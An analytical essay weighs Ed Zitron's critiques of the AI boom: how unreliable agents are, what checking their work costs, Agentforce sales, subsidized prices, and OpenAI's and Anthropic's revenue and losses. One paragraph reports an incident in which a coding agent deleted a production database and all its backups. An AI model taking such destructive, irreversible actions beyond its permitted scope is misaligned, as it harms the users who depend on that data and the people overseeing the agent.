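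In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, Zitron still says companies can't justify their spending partly because AI is "too inconsistent and unreliable". This complaint is much easier to defend than his claim that the models stopped improving, since the agent that did so well on the Remote Labor Index still failed almost three projects in five.

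## Does unreliability make agents commercially unviable?

An agent that fails three projects in five could still be worth buying if it saves enough money on the other two. Zitron thinks the savings disappear because somebody has to set agents up and check their work for mistakes, which uses up the time they were supposed to save. Agents are also expensive to run. He concludes that customers won't pay what agents cost to provide, and that the companies selling them will be in trouble once investors stop covering the difference.

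Zitron tends to conflate two conclusions, that agents aren't worth buying and that nobody can sell them at a profit. A company that charges $20 for a service that costs $30 to provide will lose money, but its customers may be getting a bargain. Zitron also says AI companies subsidize their prices. If they do, agents are more likely to be worth buying, at least for now.

### What checking costs

Suppose a person does a task for $50. An agent can attempt it for $2, somebody checks every result, and the person redoes whatever the agent got wrong. With a 35 percent success rate and $10 checks, the average cost is $2 + $10 + (0.65 × $50), or $44.50, which saves $5.50 a task. The saving depends heavily on the cost of checking and on what happens when a check misses an error.

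| Success rate | Cost of each check | Failures the check misses | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $10 | None | $44.50 | $5.50 |
| 35% | $20 | None | $54.50 | −$4.50 |
| 80% | $20 | None | $32 | $18 |
| 80% | $20 | One in ten, costing $2,000 each | $71 | −$21 |

Zitron is right that checking can cancel the whole saving, but it doesn't always. At these prices, an agent with a 35 percent success rate is worth using if a check costs less than $15.50, and one with an 80 percent success rate if a check costs less than $38. When Anthropic announced that its finance product had scored 55.3 percent on a test for finance agents, Zitron wrote that he would not tolerate something being "55% good". In this example, that agent would save money if a check cost less than about $25. The main difficulty is that checking a financial model properly may take nearly as long as building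 one.

In the table's last row, two tasks in a hundred go wrong without anyone noticing, which adds $40 to the average cost. The example unrealistically assumes that the human never makes a mistake. A person who made the same $2,000 error once in a hundred tasks would cost $70 a task, which closes most of the gap. Zitron dislikes this comparison because people have experience and can adapt, while an LLM "doesn't know anything". That's a good reason to expect an agent to make different mistakes, but a buyer still has to compare how often each goes wrong and how much damage results.

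Zitron's most striking example of an expensive mistake comes from *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, where he says that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted an entire production database (the live records a piece of software depends on) and all its backups. He doesn't say what the loss cost, and one incident can't show how often agents do this. Backups normally make such a mistake easy to fix, but here the agent could delete them too. Keeping them out of its reach would have limited the damage without making the model more reliable. Restrictions like this are sensible, though each one also reduces the work the agent can do alone.

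### What buyers have to show for it

Zitron argues that executives buy AI without measuring what they get, so their heavy spending doesn't show that it is useful. He cites Uber, which used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, partly because it encouraged employees to waste money by publishing a leaderboard of the heaviest users. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said that the cost was becoming "harder to justify" because he couldn't connect it to more useful features for customers, though he thought that more was probably getting shipped. Uber's experience shows that the company didn't know what it was getting for its money, but it doesn't show that it was getting nothing.

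Zitron also says that code written by LLMs added 29,000 hours a month to the work of software reviewers at Zillow, the property website. At $100 an hour, that would be $2.9 million a month. It's a good example of checking becoming a large expense, but the net cost also depends on how many hours Zillow's programmers saved by not writing the code themselves.

For broader evidence, Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, quotes a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. This seriously undermines the claim that AI has already transformed business. It's weaker evidence about whether a particular agent is worth buying, because one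 department's savings may not noticeably change an average of 493 companies. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

Customer service is a more promising place for an unreliable agent, because companies don't usually check each answer before the customer sees it. Salesforce charged $2 a conversation for Agentforce when Zitron wrote about it in 2025. If a conversation with a human costs $8, an agent at that price saves money if it resolves more than one in four. But customers then have to deal with the mistakes, and may leave. Zitron cites Klarna, a payments company that said its chatbots did the work of 700 people and then had to rehire humans after a wave of complaints.

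Salesforce has offered something close to the measurement Zitron asks for. Benioff said in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of AI agents. If each of those jobs cost $50,000 a year, the cut would save $200 million a year. This figure is less persuasive because it depends on the word of Benioff, whose company sells the agents. It also leaves out what the agents cost to run, and Salesforce might have cut some of those jobs anyway.

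Agentforce's sales have grown but remain small for Salesforce. In *Reality Check*, Zitron cited a report in The Information that the product would not lift Salesforce's sales growth in 2025, and noted that customers also had to pay for the company's Data Cloud. Agentforce's annualized revenue reached $800 million and then, in 2026, $1.2 billion. Zitron compared the $800 million with Salesforce's quarterly revenue of $11 billion or more. Even $1.2 billion a year is only about $300 million a quarter, less than 3 percent of Salesforce's total. Benioff can fairly call Agentforce a fast-growing product, but these figures don't show whether it makes a profit.

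### Subsidized prices

The companies that build and run the models have the largest costs. In *I Will Never Respect A Website*, Zitron calls any AI subscription "massively subsidized". He says Anthropic let people on $100 and $200 monthly plans use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill by. Anthropic then tightened the limits, he says, so someone who had paid for a year got much less than they expected.

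He has a point about the limits, because a company that builds its routine around a cheap agent may later be unable to afford that routine. But the thousands of dollars are what the tokens would have cost at list price. Anthropic's cost is lower if the list price includes a profit, and subscribers who use little may make up for some of those who use a lot.

Higher prices would also affect some uses much more than others. If an attempt cost $10 instead of $2 in the earlier example, an agent with an 80 percent success rate and $20 checks would still save $10 a task. The agent with a 35 percent success rate and $10 checks would go from saving $5.50 to losing $2.50. A price rise would therefore probably end many of the less successful uses first, leaving vendors with fewer customers, but ones who got more from the product.

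Zitron overstated OpenAI's running costs in *Reality Check*. He compared the roughly $6 billion OpenAI expected to spend on inference in 2025 with the roughly $8 billion it expected from ChatGPT subscriptions, and wrote that providing ChatGPT would use 75 percent of the money it brought in. But the $6 billion also covered running the models that OpenAI sells to other companies. Inference would take 46 percent of the $13 billion OpenAI expected in total revenue, though the company would still have other large costs, including training new models.

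### OpenAI's forecasts

In the same newsletter, Zitron mocked a forecast that OpenAI would make $3 billion from agents in 2025, three times what it had reportedly earned in 2024 from selling other companies access to its models. He saw "no evidence that OpenAI even has a marketable agent product". The forecast revenue appeared to come largely from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which had said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products.

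OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what its agents earned that year, so outsiders can't tell how close it came. Zitron was right to distrust the figure. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's biggest investors, and an investor's promise to buy the product is weak evidence that anyone else wants it.

Zitron was much less successful in predicting OpenAI's total revenue. He called its projections "utterly ridiculous", including one of $29 billion for 2026. Zitron's own *Running Dry* (2026) gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of that year and $6.7 billion for the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported about $10 billion for the third. The total for nine months is about $22.4 billion, so OpenAI would still reach $29 billion if its revenue fell by a third in the last quarter. Luu also notes that OpenAI has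 so far met a forecast that Zitron had called "so egregious" that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime.

OpenAI spent heavily to achieve this growth. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter, which leaves out some costs, at $10.9 billion, so the company was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. OpenAI found the customers Zitron said it couldn't, but he was right that they wouldn't by themselves make it profitable.

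### Anthropic's short-lived profit

Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs. In May 2026 it forecast revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron replied that the company might have cut back on training for a while or counted annual commitments early. Elsewhere he argued that Elon Musk had discounted Anthropic's computing power for May and June, which made its costs look lower than they would be later.

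Anthropic's profit didn't last. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This bears out Zitron's warning that one good quarter proved little. But the loss was only about 3 percent of revenue, and Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained in February that an AI company has to order computing power a year or two in advance and could go bankrupt if it orders too much. If it orders too little, it has to pay extra to buy more at short notice.

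Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, far larger than its $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the net loss largely to computing costs, but the operating loss would already include those. Fortune more plausibly attributes most of the net loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares.

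You can't compare Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's head of sales, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's way of counting sales through cloud companies overstated its annualized revenue by about $8 billion. Counting those sales in full raises a company's reported revenue, but it doesn't hide a loss, because the cloud companies' share then appears as an expense.

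Zitron had also suspected that Anthropic's revenue figures were wrong, and suggested as much after a spreadsheet he built put its 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found that the mistakes were in the spreadsheet. Luu recounts that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated two months in the late summer and autumn as one, and skipped the end of October. Another reader found that it included the date 30 February.

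Losing an autumn month made a big difference because Anthropic was growing so quickly. In his Where's Your Ed At article *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*, Zitron puts the company's revenue at $116 million in March 2025 and $1.16 billion in February 2026. Lee found that the numbers added up once he corrected the errors.

It's less clear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents. In February 2026 the company said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion in total. That is about 18 percent, but it leaves out the coding tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Zitron says two of these, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, were Anthropic's largest customers, and that Cursor was spending more than its revenue on models. If so, Cursor's investors were funding part of Anthropic's revenue. Zitron had also doubted that anyone would buy Cursor.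 According to Luu, it later sold for $60 billion, though a high price doesn't prove that its business makes money.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that make mistakes and need checking, so unreliability doesn't explain why OpenAI lost so much more. Anthropic nearly broke even anyway, so people will pay roughly what an agent costs to provide even when it isn't reliable enough to work alone.

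### Whether the demand will last

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks agents have changed the economics of AI for good. He wrote there in *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026) that he no longer believed AI was in a bubble. Like Zitron, he starts with the problem that early chatbots made things up, so users had to check everything. Later models reasoned about their answers before giving them, and coding agents now do much of the checking themselves.

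This takes much more computing power, because one job may require many calls to a model. Thompson doesn't think that will put companies off, since they already pay their workers and will pay to make them more productive. He also thinks demand can grow without everyone learning to use agents, because one person can direct several at once.

Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to keep a good share of the money. He argues that an agent works well only when its model and the software controlling it fit closely together. This makes it harder for customers to switch to the cheapest model, so competition pushes profits down less than it would if models were interchangeable. His example is Microsoft, which had wanted customers to be able to swap models freely but then built its Copilot Cowork agent around the same approach as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Microsoft included the agent in a package costing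 $99 per employee per month, about twice the price of its previous top package.

Thompson explains how an agent can be worth buying even though its model makes mistakes. If spending another $5 on having the agent check its own work cuts the cost of a person's final check from $20 to $5, the buyer comes out ahead. He limits this claim to work that software can verify, such as coding, so it doesn't help much with hospital appointments or market research. His evidence for lasting profits is also weaker than his evidence for demand. Customers may want more computing power than the industry can supply and still be unwilling to pay enough to make it profitable.

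Anthropic has made spending commitments that depend on customers paying. Rubio-Licht reports that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the spending through 2030 would be roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Anthropic also told investors that much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its products and isn't secured by long-term contracts. If companies like Uber decide to spend less, Anthropic's income could fall quickly while its obligations stay the same. In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron argues persuasively that this makes it a completely different company from the one that reported a profit in the second quarter.

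By November 2026, Zitron was putting more weight on funding than on what agents could do. He wrote in *Running Dry* that "all of this ends when the money runs out", and that it was now starting to. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and planned to seek up to $20 billion more. Zitron says the $11 billion wouldn't cover even one quarter of its computing costs.

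By his own figures, OpenAI seems to have more time than this implies. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and later received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. Even after two quarters of losses as large as the third quarter's, it would have enough left to cover more than two years of losses at that rate. It will have less time if its computing bills grow faster than its revenue.
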